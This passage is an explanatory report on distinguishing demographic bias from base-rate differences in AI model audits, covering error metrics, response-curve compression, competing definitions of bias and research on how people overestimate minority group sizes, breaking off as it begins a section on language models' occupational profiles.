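# Telling demographic bias from differences in outcome rates in audits of AI models

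## Base rates, response curves and what an audit can call bias

An audit of an AI model is a structured test in which the auditor gives the model cases to judge, or collects judgments it has already made, and looks for patterns in the answers. Many audits look for demographic bias by comparing the model's answers or mistakes for women and men, black and white people, or old and young people. Lenders, employers and courts rely on model predictions when they make decisions about people, so a difference between groups can cause someone to lose a loan, a job or their liberty.

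Auditors often find that a model's outputs differ between demographic groups, but interpreting those differences is harder. The model may treat the groups differently, or it may apply one rule to everybody while the groups differ in the outcome it predicts, such as how many of their members repay their debts. The share of a group for whom the outcome is true is the group's *base rate*, and much of the difficulty comes from differences in base rates.

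### Two ways to run an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, though it had a narrower meaning in the social sciences, where it originated. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups in the United States worked with researchers to document discrimination, and in the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large tests in which real people went looking for homes. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes a classic study in which pairs of observers, some white and some from an ethnic minority, visited twenty-five apartment houses with vacancies and all told the same story about themselves.

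The *matched-pair audit* comes from this tradition. It tests two cases that are identical except for the group that they name or signal. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how the economists Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Bertrand and Mullainathan later applied this method to invented résumés, which they sent in response to job advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a callback than identical ones with black-sounding names.

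This design is easy to apply to a language model, since the auditor need only change a name in the text and run it again. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. The auditor does not have to know who would have repaid the loan or done the job well, but somebody has to decide what "identical except for race" means. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and an employer may dislike a name because it is unfamiliar. Holding clothes, manner and neighbourhood constant also removes some of the channels through which discrimination works, so according to the textbook, such studies probably understate it.

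The other main design compares a model's outputs for real groups with known outcomes. The auditor takes people the model has scored, waits to see who defaults or reoffends, and counts the errors in each group. Sometimes the auditor instead compares the model's answer with a known statistic, such as the share of nurses who are women. This design doesn't require inventing pairs of people who differ in only one respect, but real groups differ in many respects, including their base rates. Some outcomes may also be missing. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

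### The error measures, from one table

Suppose a model scores the default risk of loan applicants in two groups of 1,000 each. For simplicity, every score is either 20 or 60 per cent, and the lender flags everyone who scores 60. Assume also that the scores capture all that anyone could know about an applicant's risk, and that the lender makes every loan anyway for the test, so auditors can see every outcome.

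| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 60%, flagged | 500 | 250 |
| – default | 300 | 150 |
| – repay | 200 | 100 |
| Score 20%, not flagged | 500 | 750 |
| – default | 100 | 150 |
| – repay | 400 | 600 |
| Base rate of default | 40% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

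The *raw gap* is the difference between the groups' average answers, decisions or errors with nothing held constant. Here the lender flags 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, a raw gap of 25 points. Some legal tests start from a figure of this kind. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) notes that, under US guidelines on hiring, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender turned down everyone it flagged, group A's approval rate would be two-thirds of group B's, which would fail the hiring standard. A model that flagged exactly the people who go on to default would flag 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. It would pass, with approval rates of 60 and 70 per cent, but would still have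 a raw gap of 10 points. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows more generally that when base rates differ, a perfect predictor cannot have equal rates of positive predictions.

*Calibration* means that, within each group, x per cent of the people who score x per cent have the outcome. The table's scores are calibrated, because in both groups 60 per cent of those who score 60 default, as do 20 per cent of those who score 20. But calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse black applicants and therefore scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants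 from poorer neighbourhoods. The table therefore also assumes that its scores leave out no information that would help predict default.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. In group A, the model flags 200 of the 600 people who repay, or 33 per cent; in group B, it flags 100 of 700, or 14 per cent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. It misses 100 of 400 defaulters in group A, or 25 per cent, and 150 of 300 in group B, or 50 per cent. An auditor who looked only at these two rates would conclude that the model's errors disadvantage group A and favour group B. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 60 per cent in both groups, so an audit based only on that measure would find no disparity.

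All of these figures come from one rule, applied without regard to group, and they differ only because the groups are spread differently across the two scores. Average outcomes and error rates depend on a group's whole spread of risk, not only on the decision-maker's threshold, a problem that economists and statisticians call *infra-marginality*. Corbett-Davies and Goel find the false positive rate especially sensitive to the base rate. It can even improve for reasons that are bad for the group. In their example, prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people, which brings many low-risk defendants into the system and lowers the false positive rate for black defendants. The same effect appears in the loan table if group A gains 500 applicants, all with a score of 20, of whom 400 repay. Nobody is treated differently, but the false positive rate drops from 33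 per cent to 20 per cent because the same 200 mistaken flags are now divided by 1,000 repayers.

The positive predictive value can also differ between groups when a model is calibrated. It is equal in the table only because every flagged applicant has the same score. Garg and colleagues construct a calibrated model that gives each person a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of repaying and predicts that everybody at 50 or above will repay. That is 60 people in each group of 100. In one group 40 of the 60 repay, and in the other 35 do, because fewer of its members score 75. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against inferring from a lower default rate among women who receive loans than among men that the bank holds women to a stricter standard. A single standard produces the same difference when more of the approved men are close to the cut-off.

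A *conditional gap* is the difference that remains between people or groups with the same true rate, risk or outcome. Its size can depend on which of these is held constant. Among applicants with the same risk, the conditional gap in the table is zero, because everyone at 60 gets a flag and nobody at 20 does. Among applicants with the same outcome, a gap of 19 points remains for those who repay. Risk is what a decision-maker could have known beforehand, and the outcome is what happened later. No threshold would make all the measures agree here, and in general they cannot all be equal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a result made famous by the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), Jack Bandy's review of algorithm audits, argues that an audit needs a convincing baseline for comparison because an auditor can almost always find some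 metric that suggests inequity.

### Response curves

A gap between groups can appear even when the model follows the same rule for every group. Such an artefact arises either because the error measure changes with the base rate or because the response is curved.

A *response curve* is the function that turns the true rate, or the evidence in a case, into the answer a person or model gives. On a graph of answers against true rates, perfect answers lie on the diagonal. Real answers often show *compression*, a pull towards some middle value, so that low rates come out too high and high rates too low.

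Suppose a model estimates the share of people who own a home in each of three groups. It answers 25 per cent when the true share is 10, 50 when it is 50, and 75 when it is 90. (These answers come from halving the *log-odds* of the true share, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which puts probabilities on a scale without end points.) An auditor who subtracts the true shares from the answers will correctly find that the model overstates home ownership by 15 points in the first group, gets the second right, and understates the third by 15 points. But these errors are not evidence that the model treats the groups differently, because they depend only on the true share. If the first group's true share were 90 per cent, the model would understate it by 15 points instead of overstating it.

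A model's error is the same at every true rate only if its answers rise point for point with the truth. If the answers follow a straight line flatter than the diagonal, the error changes with the true rate. A curved response also stretches differences between groups in one part of the scale and shrinks them in another. On the curve above, groups with true rates of 2 and 10 per cent get answers of 12.5 and 25 per cent, so a true difference of 8 points grows to 12.5. Between true rates of 50 and 90 per cent, a difference of 40 points shrinks to 25.

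To test for bias, an auditor can compare groups that have the same true rate. If two groups both have a true rate of 10 per cent and the model answers 25 for one and 35 for the other, a single curve relating true rates to answers cannot explain the 10-point difference. If no two groups have the same true rate, the auditor can fit one curve to all the groups and see which ones lie off it. A curve of the wrong shape can create apparent bias or hide real bias.

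The response curve also affects matched pairs, even though the two cases in a pair have the same merits. Here the horizontal axis shows the strength of the evidence. Suppose that changing the name always raises the log-odds of approval by 0.5. An applicant with a 50 per cent chance of approval moves to 62 per cent, and one with a 98 per cent chance moves to just under 99. The visible gap is more than ten times larger for the first applicant. Statisticians use the term *ceiling and floor effects* when differences shrink because the answers are already near the top or bottom of the scale.

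*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on yes-or-no requests. The set was designed to be balanced, but many requests drew a near-certain yes or no whoever was asking. The paper therefore reports group averages both for all requests and for those with an average chance of "yes" between 5 and 95 per cent.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven language models assign one of five priority levels to paired emergency calls that differed in a person's race, gender or religious appearance. Six of the fifteen scenario pairs produced gaps near zero in every model and in both languages tested. All six described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The gaps were concentrated in calls without signs of a threat. The near-zero result is good news for someone reporting a stabbing, whatever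 the reason for it, but an auditor can infer little from it about the ambiguous calls, because the evidence of violence may have determined the priority regardless of the demographic cue. An average over all scenarios therefore depends heavily on the mix, and an audit made up mostly of hostage situations would have found little or no gap in the same eleven models.

### Three meanings of "bias"

This report has so far used "bias" without a fixed meaning, and the literature gives it several. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call the word overloaded. Standards bodies also define it in more than one way. Schwartz and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quote a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in which bias is a deviation from the truth. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues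 (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, quote a technical report that the ISO published with a sister body, which defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats people, groups or objects. This second definition does not mention truth, and read literally it covers the raw gap of a perfect predictor. Barr and colleagues therefore distinguish the bias a system needs to sort cases at all from unwanted bias. They also note that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

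Audits of models mix three meanings in particular.

If bias means answers that differ from the truth, the home-ownership model is biased wherever its curve leaves the diagonal. Someone who wants to detect discrimination will object that the model is merely inaccurate, and by the same rule for everyone. The opposite objection is that a model can match the facts and still do harm. Schwartz and colleagues consider the statistical definition too narrow for the risks AI poses. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that we could measure crime perfectly. The data would then be free of statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social injustice, including in what a society chooses to define as a crime.

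One definition of bias counts any use of group membership. Under this definition, a model is unbiased if changing only the group never changes its answer. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this principle *anti-classification*. It is close to what a matched-pair audit measures and to what US law calls disparate treatment. The principle is appealing because people have a claim to be judged on their own record. It forbids *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person differently because of their group's average outcome. For example, an employer breaks the rule if he hires a man over an equally qualified woman because he expects women to take more time off, even if that expectation is accurate.

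People who care about accurate treatment object that ignoring gender or race can itself be unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, but the COMPAS risk score ignored gender. In Broward County, Florida, less than 50 per cent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men with the same score. A judge who followed the score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Ignoring race also does not guarantee equal results for equal conduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate that an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City, without access to race, recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct.

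Bias can be defined as a conditional gap, meaning that a model's answers differ between groups for whom the truth is the same. A compressed response curve does not count as bias under this definition, nor does a raw gap that vanishes between people of equal risk. The New York algorithm does count, although it did not use race as an input. Those who think a model should never use demographic information will object that this definition is too permissive, because a score can pass even if it uses gender to improve its accuracy.

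A deeper objection is that a base rate may be the product of past injustice, and an auditor who conditions on it takes that injustice as given. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the underlying disagreement about equal opportunity. The narrow view is that decision-makers should treat people alike if they are alike now. The broad view is that society should arrange its schools and other institutions so that people of equal ability and ambition have equal prospects. A middle view is that decision-makers should discount differences that injustice produced. Texas, for example, guarantees places at its state-funded universities to the top 10 per cent of every high school's graduates, whatever the school's resources. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that the middle view, if pushed far enough, could require a bank to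 make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel write that differences in reoffending rates are themselves a product of past social and economic discrimination. They argue that it would still be misleading to call an algorithm unfair because it identifies existing patterns accurately, and that policymakers can try to reduce the differences by other means. People who do call such an algorithm unfair may agree with them on all the facts but disagree about whether a decision-maker who did not cause an injustice has a duty to correct for it.

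The recorded outcomes may also be skewed, and whether they are is an empirical question. Black and white Americans who commit the same minor drug offence face different chances of arrest, so an auditor who matches people on arrests has not matched them on conduct. The conditional gap can then be zero because the model and the recorded outcomes share the same error, as happened with a health-care score that predicted cost when it should have predicted illness.

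Below, "bias" without further qualification means a difference in a model's answers between people from different groups for whom the true answer is the same. We chose this meaning because it suits the question of whether a gap comes from the model's rule or from the groups' different circumstances, which neither of the other meanings can answer alone. It leaves open whether those circumstances are just. Someone could accept every number in the loan table and still call the lender's rule biased because they think a lender should disregard a default rate that past exclusion helped to create.

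## People's estimates of the size of minority groups

The clearest known case of a response curve mistaken for prejudice comes from opinion surveys. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 US adult citizens to guess what percentage of American adults belong to each of 43 groups. On average, respondents guessed that 41 per cent of adults were Black, when the true share was 12 per cent. They guessed 27 per cent for Muslims (true share 1), 30 for Jews (2) and 21 for transgender people (0.6).

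Earlier surveys in many countries had found similar errors, which researchers usually attributed to something about the particular group. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, describe the main explanations, which are that people may overestimate the size of groups that they fear, that they often meet, or that get a lot of media coverage. Bloomberg, for example, suggested that Americans overestimate the number of gay people because of characters in television shows such as *Modern Family*. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, treated people's percentage guesses as an indirect measure of prejudice.

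Several of YouGov's results count against the idea that people overestimate minority groups because they fear them. If fear were the cause, members of a group should guess its size more accurately than outsiders do, but Black respondents put the Black share at 52 per cent and everyone else put it at about 39. First-generation immigrants put their own share of adults at 40 per cent, while non-immigrants put it at 31 and the true figure was 14. Respondents also put left-handed people, a group few people fear, at 34 per cent, about three times the true share. They underestimated large groups, such as Christians (58 per cent, true share 70) and adults with a high school degree (65, true share 89). They were most accurate about groups close to half the population, such as married people (55, true share 51).

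### The log-odds curve

People's estimates are compressed towards a value near 50 per cent. Landy and colleagues explain this with a formula that psychologists had already used for judgments of risk and probability. The formula rests on two ideas about how people estimate proportions.

The first idea is that people think of a proportion as odds, the ratio of those in the group to those outside it, and perceive those odds on a logarithmic scale. A group that makes up 20 per cent of a population has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. On the log-odds scale, 20 per cent is about as far from 50 per cent as it is from 6 per cent.

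The second idea is that people who are unsure mix what they know about a group with an expectation about how large groups usually are. Write *p* for the true share, *p0* for the expected share, *r* for the answer and *b* for the weight that a person gives to their own information. With logit(*p*) standing for the log-odds of *p*, and assuming that the information itself is accurate, the answer is

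logit(*r*) = *b* · logit(*p*) + (1 − *b*) · logit(*p0*)

If *b* is 1, the answer equals the truth. If *b* is 0, the person gives the same answer, *p0*, for every group. For values in between, the formula is a straight line on the log-odds scale and a flattened S on the ordinary percentage scale. Taking the logarithms away gives an equivalent version that is easier to work with by hand:

*r*/(1 − *r*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*b* × (*p0*/(1 − *p0*))^(1 − *b*)

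Now let *b* be 0.5 and *p0* be 50 per cent. The expected odds are then 1 and drop out of the product, so the odds of the answer are the square root of the true odds. (The home-ownership figures in the previous section came from this curve.)

| True share | True odds | Square root | Answer | Answer ÷ true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.042 | 0.204 | 17% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% | 1.7 |
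| 80% | 4 | 2 | 67% | 0.8 |

Someone who answers in this way applies the same rule to both groups, but overstates the 4 per cent group more than fourfold and the 20 per cent group by two thirds. The two errors are almost the same in percentage points, at about 13 each, but a researcher who compared the ratios might conclude that people are especially prone to exaggerate the size of the smaller group.

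YouGov's respondents compressed their answers more than this. Setting *b* to 0.25 and leaving *p0* at 50 per cent gives 24 per cent for Muslims, 38 for Black Americans, 55 for Christians and 63 for high school graduates, all within about 3 points of the survey averages. Both settings are round numbers chosen to fit the survey, so the match is only an illustration, but it shows that the formula can come close using no information about a group except its actual size.

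### Why people might answer this way

Landy and colleagues interpret the curve as Bayesian, meaning that it describes how a sensible person combines evidence with prior expectations. Their example is a person asked what share of Americans are Cambodian American. The person may have met almost none, which suggests a tiny share. But most groups that people talk about are much larger, and one person's acquaintances are a small and unrepresentative sample. The person can therefore reasonably suspect that there are more Cambodian Americans than they have noticed, and guess higher. The true share is about 0.07 per cent, so that guess is too high.

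The weight *b* can be derived by assuming that a person's evidence about a group, on the log-odds scale, scatters around the truth with variance *s*², and that the person expects group sizes to scatter around logit(*p0*) with variance *t*². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives the weighted average in the formula as the best estimate, with *b* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²). Noisier evidence makes *s*² larger and *b* smaller. This strategy reduces the average error over many groups, but the estimates are still predictably too high for small groups and too low for large ones. For *p0*, the average size of all the groups one could ask about is 50 per cent, because every group has a complement (Asian Americans and everyone else).

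If this is right, less certain people should compress more. Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in *The psychophysics of society*. They estimated a separate slope for each of 400 online participants and compared it with the person's scores on short tests of political knowledge and numeracy. People who scored worse on either test relied more on the expected value. Age, gender, party and the other personal characteristics they recorded had no significant association with the slope.

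A later experiment can be read as moving *p0*. In 2025 YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups. Half of them first saw some reference figures, for instance that 3 per cent of adults would be 7.8 million people and 20 per cent would be 52 million. YouGov hoped this would make the guesses more accurate, but it lowered them for all five groups. The guesses became more accurate for transgender people and gun owners and less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and the overall error rose. This would be expected if respondents took the two low reference figures as a hint about the size of a typical group.

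Estimates can be compressed toward the middle of the scale without Bayesian reasoning. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, simulated a survey in which half the respondents know the exact answer and the other half pick a number at random between 0 and 100. The average answer is then half the true share plus 25 points, so a group of 1 per cent gets an average guess of 25.5, even though no respondent has any expectation about typical groups. In YouGov's data, the median guess for transgender people was 12 per cent and the mean was 21, which suggests that wild guesses do raise the average. The choice between these mechanisms matters less for detecting bias than for establishing what people really believe, because in either case the error depends on the size of the group and not on who is in it.

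### What the reanalyses found

Landy and colleagues applied the formula to two international surveys that others had cited as evidence of ignorance or prejudice. In the first, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries what share of their country's population belonged to each of seven groups, including Muslims, immigrants, Christians and the unemployed. That gave 98 average estimates. In the second, part of the European Social Survey, 38,339 people in 20 countries estimated what share of their country's population was born abroad.

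People overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones in 95 of the 98 Ipsos averages and 19 of the 20 European ones. When the researchers measured the answers' distance from the fitted curve instead of from the true shares, the typical error (the root-mean-square error) fell from 17 percentage points to 6 in the Ipsos data and from 9 to 5 in the European data. The curve therefore predicted, from group size alone, most of the error that had looked like ignorance about particular groups.

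The differences between the answers and the curve are called *residuals*, and any group-specific bias should show up in them. Respondents in every country in the Ipsos survey overestimated the immigrant population, in some cases by a factor of eight, yet most of the residuals were negative, meaning that the estimates were lower than the curve predicted for a group of that size. Landy and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains the guesses by attitudes to immigration also has to explain why they were not even higher.

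They also report that the residual had the opposite sign from the raw error for 43 of the 98 Ipsos items. The Psychonomic Society's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a plain-language account of the study, treats the even scatter of residuals on both sides of the curve as a sign that prejudice isn't involved. The scatter is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve fitted to a set of points runs through the middle of them, so some residuals will be positive and others negative whatever caused the errors. The small size of the residuals and the direction of the ones for immigrants are better evidence.

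Landy and colleagues used national averages in both surveys, and the average of many people's log-odds curves is not exactly a log-odds curve. Marghetis and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting individual answers. Their 24 items covered the full range of percentages and included some that should arouse no feelings, such as the share of Americans who live east of the Mississippi or are younger than 95. Participants overestimated the size of all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated the size of all 10 that made up more than half.

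The paper reports that the root-mean-square error fell from 0.043 to 0.017. These are probably mean *squared* errors, because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average absolute error, which the paper reports as 13.8 percentage points. If so, the typical error fell from about 21 points to 13. The curve still helps a great deal, but individual answers remain much noisier than national averages.

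Here too, some errors changed sign when measured against the curve instead of the true values. Participants guessed that 73 per cent of adults have a high school diploma, well below the true 88 per cent but above the 69 per cent that the curve predicted. Their guesses for Asian Americans were above the true share but below the curve's prediction.

The largest analysis, *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025), used 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. It compared racial groups with non-racial ones and with entirely non-political ones, such as Americans who hold a valid passport or own a washing machine. People made the same errors about all of them, and the general rescaling account predicted their estimates far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. Guay and colleagues claim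 that rescaling explains "much of" the systematic error, which leaves some room for other causes. Landy and colleagues said in 2017 that biases about particular groups were probably widespread but smaller than people had assumed.

### Testing for bias with a shared curve

The method behind these studies works for any judge that answers in percentages, including language models, whose estimates researchers have compared with official figures.

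1. Collect many groups whose true shares are known and cover the whole range from near 0 to near 100 per cent. Include neutral items, such as car owners or left-handed people, and decide which ones are neutral before looking at the answers.
2. Convert the true shares and the answers to log-odds. Shares of exactly 0 or 100 per cent have no log-odds, so they need a small adjustment. Marghetis and colleagues changed them to 0.1 and 99.9 per cent.
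3. Fit one straight line to all the items together. Its slope is *b*, and its intercept is (1 − *b*) · logit(*p0*), which gives *p0*.
4. Calculate each item's residual, the answer minus the value on the line.
5. Compare the residuals of different groups at the same true share. If the answers for one kind of group lie consistently above those for neutral items of equal size, by more than the usual scatter, the shared curve cannot explain the difference.

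When several groups are the same size, an auditor can skip the fitting and compare the answers directly. The table does this for YouGov's 2022 averages, using the survey figures in YouGov's article and those that Navarro reproduces.

| True share | Average guesses |
|---|---|
| About 1% | Muslims 27%, Native Americans 27%, households with incomes over $500,000 26%, transgender people 21% |
| About 3% | Gay men and lesbians 30%, residents of New York City 30%, atheists 33% |
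| About 12% | Black Americans 41%, left-handed people 34% |

Respondents' guess for Muslims is 1 point higher than their guess for rich households, though it looks like an exaggeration by a factor of 27. They gave the same figure for gay men and lesbians as for New Yorkers. Their figure for transgender people is lower than the others in its row, partly because of rounding. The true share is 0.6 per cent, and on a curve this flat the answer would fall by 2 or 3 points as the true share falls from 1 to 0.6 per cent. The last row is less reassuring, because respondents put Black Americans 7 points higher than left-handed people, whose true share is 10 to 12 per cent. A single pair of items cannot show why, but the size of the groups does not explain this conditional gap.

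Navarro fitted a straight line to YouGov's items and found six that lay more than 8.5 points from it. For three of these, including the transgender item, respondents were closer to the truth than the line predicted. For the other three, they were further away. They overestimated gun ownership (54 per cent, true share 32) and obesity (56, true share 42), and underestimated the share of people who had read a book in the past year (50, true share 77). Navarro discounts the obesity result because the everyday meaning of the word differs from the medical one. People also know some answers better than others, and a simulation that allowed for this produced about as much scatter as the real survey. A group can therefore lie off the curve simply because people know unusually much or little about it.

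The shape of the curve matters most for very small and very large groups. Navarro used a straight line on the ordinary percentage scale, which predicts guesses of about 29 per cent for a group with almost no members. A log-odds curve falls towards zero as the true share does, so it would probably predict a lower guess for transgender people and make the result for that group look less surprising.

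The test can also miss a real bias, most easily when all the groups of interest are at one end of the scale and all the neutral items are at the other. Suppose that people follow the curve with *b* = 0.5 and *p0* = 50 per cent but also inflate their estimates for every minority group by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. An auditor then fits a single line to the estimates for two minority groups and two neutral items.

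| Item | True share | Answer without bias | Answer with bias | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 4% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| Minority group | 20% | 33% | 45% | 41% |
| Neutral item | 50% | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| Neutral item | 80% | 67% | 67% | 66% |

The bias adds 8 points to the first group and 12 to the second. It also tilts the fitted curve, so the first group ends up 1 point below the curve and the second only 4 points above it. Neutral items at 4 and 20 per cent would have revealed the bias, because the answers to them would have been 17 and 33 per cent.

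Landy and colleagues' data are open to this objection. In the Ipsos survey, the small groups included Muslims, immigrants, the unemployed and pregnant teenagers, all politically charged. The European survey asked only about people born abroad. If Europeans everywhere overestimated that number for the same reason, a curve fitted to those answers alone would include the overestimation in *p0*, and the fit would not reveal it. The argument therefore depends on the neutral items that Marghetis, Guay and their colleagues added.

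The problem is worse with fewer items or a more flexible curve. If an auditor fitted a separate *p0* for each group, the curve could pass through every answer, and even a large bias would leave no residual. Even a well-designed test detects only differences between groups, because a tendency to inflate every estimate looks the same as a high *p0*.

### Differences between respondents

Much of the older evidence compares respondents with one another, rather than comparing groups using a shared curve. People who feel more threatened by minorities tend to give higher estimates of those minorities' size. Landy and colleagues point out that these people may be more hostile or may only be less certain, since a lower *b*, which reflects less certainty, also raises the estimate for a small group.

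In *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 866 Americans to study how contact and news relate to estimates of the non-white share of the population. White respondents who had people of colour among their friends, family or colleagues were more likely to overestimate that share in their neighbourhood and city. Estimates of the national share were more closely related to how often respondents thought they saw people of colour in the news. People who often followed the news were less likely to overestimate, possibly because they were more certain.

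Eminente and colleagues recorded only whether each person overestimated, meaning that the guess exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure. They chose a yes-or-no measure because someone in a neighbourhood where 5 per cent of people are non-white has far more room to overestimate than someone in a neighbourhood where 40 per cent are. This measure still depends on the true share, because a compressed curve produces overestimates only below *p0*. That dependence cannot easily explain the local finding about contact, which is that white people with non-white friends overestimated more. These people presumably tend to live in more mixed places, where the curve makes overestimation less likely. The study is observational, however, so something else about these respondents might explain the finding.

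Black respondents estimated the Black share of the population at 52 per cent, which is also hard to explain by compression. With *p0* at 50 per cent, no value of *b* can turn a true 12 per cent into 52. These respondents must have started from a higher impression of that share, and their own social circles are an obvious source.

### The minority-salience experiments

All of this assumes that people perceive the groups around them more or less accurately and distort the numbers only when they answer. Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022), in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory*, argue that the distortion starts earlier. Members of a minority stand out because they are uncommon, so people notice and remember more of them than there were. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity" and tested for it in 12 experiments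 with 942 participants.

Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* describes an experiment in which US participants looked at 20 grids of 100 faces, each for two seconds, and then estimated the percentages of Black and white faces. When 25 per cent of the faces were Black, white and Black participants both estimated about 43 per cent on average. When 45 per cent were Black, white participants estimated 59 per cent and Black participants 56 per cent. Everyone saw the same faces, so differences in neighbourhood or news coverage cannot have changed what they were judging.

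Kardosh and Sklar (2026) use two of the results against the rescaling account in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter responding to Guay and colleagues. One is that estimates went above 50 per cent when the true share was 45 per cent. Rescaling moves an answer towards *p0*, so it can produce an answer above 50 per cent in this case only if *p0* is also above 50 per cent. With *b* at 0.5, participants would have to expect a share of about 71 per cent to give an answer of 59 per cent, and it would be odd to expect a minority's share to be that high.

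Their other argument comes from an experiment that made white faces the minority. When white faces made up 25 per cent of the total, participants overestimated their share by less than when Black faces made up 25 per cent. This comparison holds *p* equal, so a shared curve cannot explain the difference. Kardosh and colleagues took it as evidence that participants' knowledge of who is a minority in American society adds to the effect.

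Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, suspected a visual cause. The original grids had a white background, against which darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with 199 participants, showing some the faces on white and others the faces on black, and found that the difference in estimates between Black and white minorities depended on the background. They then replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs and found the same pattern with another 195 participants. Because grey discs don't belong to social groups, Gayet and colleagues conclude that the original experiment does not justify a social explanation.

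Kardosh and Sklar's 2026 letter cites a preregistered replication of the difference between Black and white minorities, but it does not discuss the background. The replication shows that the difference is real but not that its cause is social, and the experiments by Gayet and colleagues are better evidence about the cause. Gayet and colleagues' objection is compatible with the broader claim about salience, because they accept that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones. Kardosh and Sklar in turn accept that rescaling probably contributes to survey answers, and neither salience nor rescaling involves hostility towards the group.

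Some evidence links overestimation to attitudes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* summarises research by Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick, who report that people exaggerate the presence of groups whose values and beliefs they see as a threat to their own. Separating this effect from compression requires comparing estimates for groups of the same size, some seen as threatening and some not, made by people who are equally sure of their answers.

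The disagreement matters for attempts to correct people's estimates. Kardosh and Sklar report that participants who learned the true share of a minority supported policies to promote diversity more than participants who relied on their own impressions. In YouGov's 2025 experiment, telling people the true sizes of groups barely changed their views on gun control or on which bathrooms transgender people should use. If Landy and colleagues are right, many respondents already had a fair idea of which groups were small, and the correction mainly taught them how to express it as a percentage.

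## Language models' pictures of who does which job

When language models invent workers for a given job, they tend to underrepresent whichever group is the minority in that job, and often leave it out almost entirely. Researchers measure this by asking a model for many fictional workers and comparing them with labour statistics. People, by contrast, usually overestimate the size of small groups.

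For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four language models to write short profiles of people in 41 US occupations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and the French model Mistral-medium. Each request named a career and asked for the person's gender and ethnicity to be included. Every model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. The researchers sent each request separately, so that a model could not balance one profile against another, and compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

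### Shift and slope

Van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group, relating its share of the profiles to its true share of the jobs. They summarised each curve with two numbers, an approach they took from earlier audits of image search results.

The *intercept* is the height of the curve at the group's median occupation. For women, this is an occupation where they hold about 36 per cent of the jobs. If the curve is at 30 per cent there, the models underrepresent women by about 6 points. The *slope* is how fast the group's share of the profiles rises as its true share rises. With a slope of 1, the two shares rise by the same amount. A slope above 1 means the models exaggerate the differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 means they understate them.

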